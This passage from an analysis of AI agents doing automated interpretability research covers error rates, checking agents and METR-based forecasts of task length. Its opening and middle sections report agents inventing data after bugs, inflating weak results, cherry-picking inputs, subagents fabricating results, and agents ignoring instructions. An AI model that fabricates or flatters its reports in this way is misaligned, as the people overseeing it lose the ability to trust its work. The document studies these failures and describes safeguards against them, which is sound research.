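Goodfire found that its agents tended to report better results than they had. When a bug stopped an experiment, an agent might invent data showing the expected trend. It might call an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal", or highlight the one input in a hundred that worked. Agents also mistook bugs for breakthroughs, for example accepting 100% accuracy from code that was obviously wrong. Goodfire's remedies include a second agent that criticises the work during or after the experiment. In one case, GPT-5 found a mistake in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

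An agent can also be too pessimistic. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports that during the overnight work, Claude wrote code with a bug that prevented it from testing its idea at all, then confidently declared that the idea didn't work. Claude found the bug and repeated the experiment only after the researcher suggested checking whether the code was running.

Wrongly rejecting an idea may be the more serious mistake for an agent looking for a new basis, because new units often perform badly until someone works out how to measure them. Neurons, for example, looked like poor parts for circuits until Arora and colleagues measured them at a different point in the MLP. An agent that had tried them only at the MLP's output would have had good reason to reject them.

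SHELDON has a partial safeguard. It treats each new observation as provisional until it recurs, and does not use provisional observations to refute a hypothesis. This would help with a mistake that occurs once, but not with a bug that gives the same wrong result every time.

The agents in the shadow evaluations were less inclined to exaggerate. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that these agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Subagents, helpers that the main agent starts for one job, invented or misreported a result five times. The main agent caught the error each time, as instructed.

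The agents' reviewers also worked fairly well. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rather than changing the data or the method. They gave too much weight to one external reviewing tool that was more generous than the others. Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the stricter reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected any paper.

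A reviewer that reads only the paper also cannot tell whether the code did what the paper claims. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that checks interpretability research by running its code. They applied it to 30 projects: ten in which agents replicated published work, ten in which agents investigated open questions, and ten done by people. The checking agent, a later version of the automated reviewer described earlier, tests each project's coherence (whether the plan, code and conclusions agree), reproducibility and generalisability.

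More than 90% of the projects failed at least one check of reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one of coherence. These figures overstate the problem, because a single failed check was enough for a project to count as failing, and the agents had often corrected an error a few steps later. Some failures were more serious. In one replication of the acronym circuit, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit and the full model, which it had calculated from only some of the examples. The rerun gave 0.72.

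Human experts found 87 failures, and the checking agent found 67 of them plus 51 that the experts had missed. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the checks. Agreement dropped to about 45% when the agent could not run the code, whether it could read the code or only the report, partly because it then marked too many items as failures.

The evaluation of the checker also has weaknesses. Each project had only one human judge, and all three judges were among the study's authors. The checker ran three times and counted an item as failed if any run failed it. If each run had an independent 5% chance of failing a sound item, at least one of the three would fail it about 14% of the time. Some of the 51 extra failures could therefore be false alarms, though the judges rated the checker's reports above 4.7 out of 5.

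### Keeping the work going for weeks

The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. It had intended to compare three methods but ignored two of them after getting some positive results from the other. Both Opus agents finished with less than half of their model budget spent, although they could check it at any time. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and used up its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nothing for the nearly 100 hours that remained.

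The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been told to get. Kirgis and colleagues think this happened because an agent on a long project has to condense its earlier work to make room for more, and loses instructions in the process. Goodfire likewise calls long-term memory a crucial limitation. Much of what a researcher knows about a project, such as which ideas failed last year and why, is in conversations that an agent never sees.

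Remembering too much can also be harmful. The SAE researcher thought that reports from earlier rounds kept Claude close to its first successful ideas, and suggested hiding the reports while it thought of new ideas. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have started subagents that knew nothing of the failed approaches, but they rarely did, though they used subagents for many other jobs.

Kirgis's co-authors disagree about the cause. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think they became locked into their early conclusions. A shadow evaluation could help settle this by restarting an agent with only the original question and a list of approaches to avoid. If the agent then proposed something better, the problem was probably lock-in.

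### A forecast based on the length of tasks

The 2025 web post that proposed a score for interpretability methods also estimated when agents could automate open-ended interpretability research, including the development of new paradigms. It estimated that agents would need to handle tasks of 40 to 1,000 hours, which is one working week to about half a working year. Assuming that the length of task agents can handle doubles every 100 to 250 days, the post gave a 66% chance that they would reach this level between 2027 and 2030.

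The doubling times came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time. Task length is how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent can work alone. METR fits a curve to each agent's results on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and finds the length at which the curve predicts 50% success.

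When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Even the lower end of the author's range is therefore beyond what METR can measure. For a rough comparison, suppose that the longest horizon was exactly 16 hours in that month. Reaching 40 hours would take 1.3 doublings, and reaching 1,000 hours would take 6:

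| Doubling time | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days (the forecast's fastest) | September 2026 | December 2027 |
| 131 days (METR's estimate for models since 2023) | October 2026 | June 2028 |
| 250 days (the forecast's slowest) | April 2027 | June 2030 |

These dates fit the forecast fairly well, but they are sensitive to METR's choice of tasks. A new set of tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and shortened the doubling time from 165 to 131 days (METR, 2026). The forecast's author also notes that it is uncertain how to convert the time researchers spend on a project into the length of a task, since people could have done some of the work in parallel.

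The shadow evaluations are consistent with METR's figures. The original papers took months of work, so an agent with a horizon of about 16 hours would be expected to fail. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, so the length of the projects doesn't fully explain their failure.

### Is a longer task a more novel one?

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole. It is hard to see how anyone could write a METR-style task for inventing a basis, because they would need to know what a good answer looked like.

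How long a person takes to have a new idea is also a poor guide to its difficulty. Cammarata thought of the V shape within seconds of looking for a common feature, but he had known the images for years, so the task could count as taking a few seconds or several years.

METR usually bases a task's length on the time taken by people who succeed, which makes sense for ordinary engineering. But if 50 researchers each spend 40 hours looking for better units and only one finds them, this would count as a 40-hour task, even though it took 2,000 hours of work to get one success.

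METR's long tasks have the same structure as research. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide them up. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Most of the hours spent on a new method go into building and testing it, so agents that can do this work alone could try far more ideas than people can. Goodfire reports that several agents given the same open question usually take different approaches, and only one of them has to succeed.

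The reply is convincing about building and testing, but how much the extra attempts help depends on what the agents propose. If each proposal has an independent 1 in 200 chance of being the right new unit, 200 proposals will include it about 63% of the time. If the model is heavily biased toward familiar units and the chance is 1 in 10,000, that falls to 2%. Hasty tests reduce the odds further. If an agent wrongly rejects the right idea half the time, the 63% drops to 39%.
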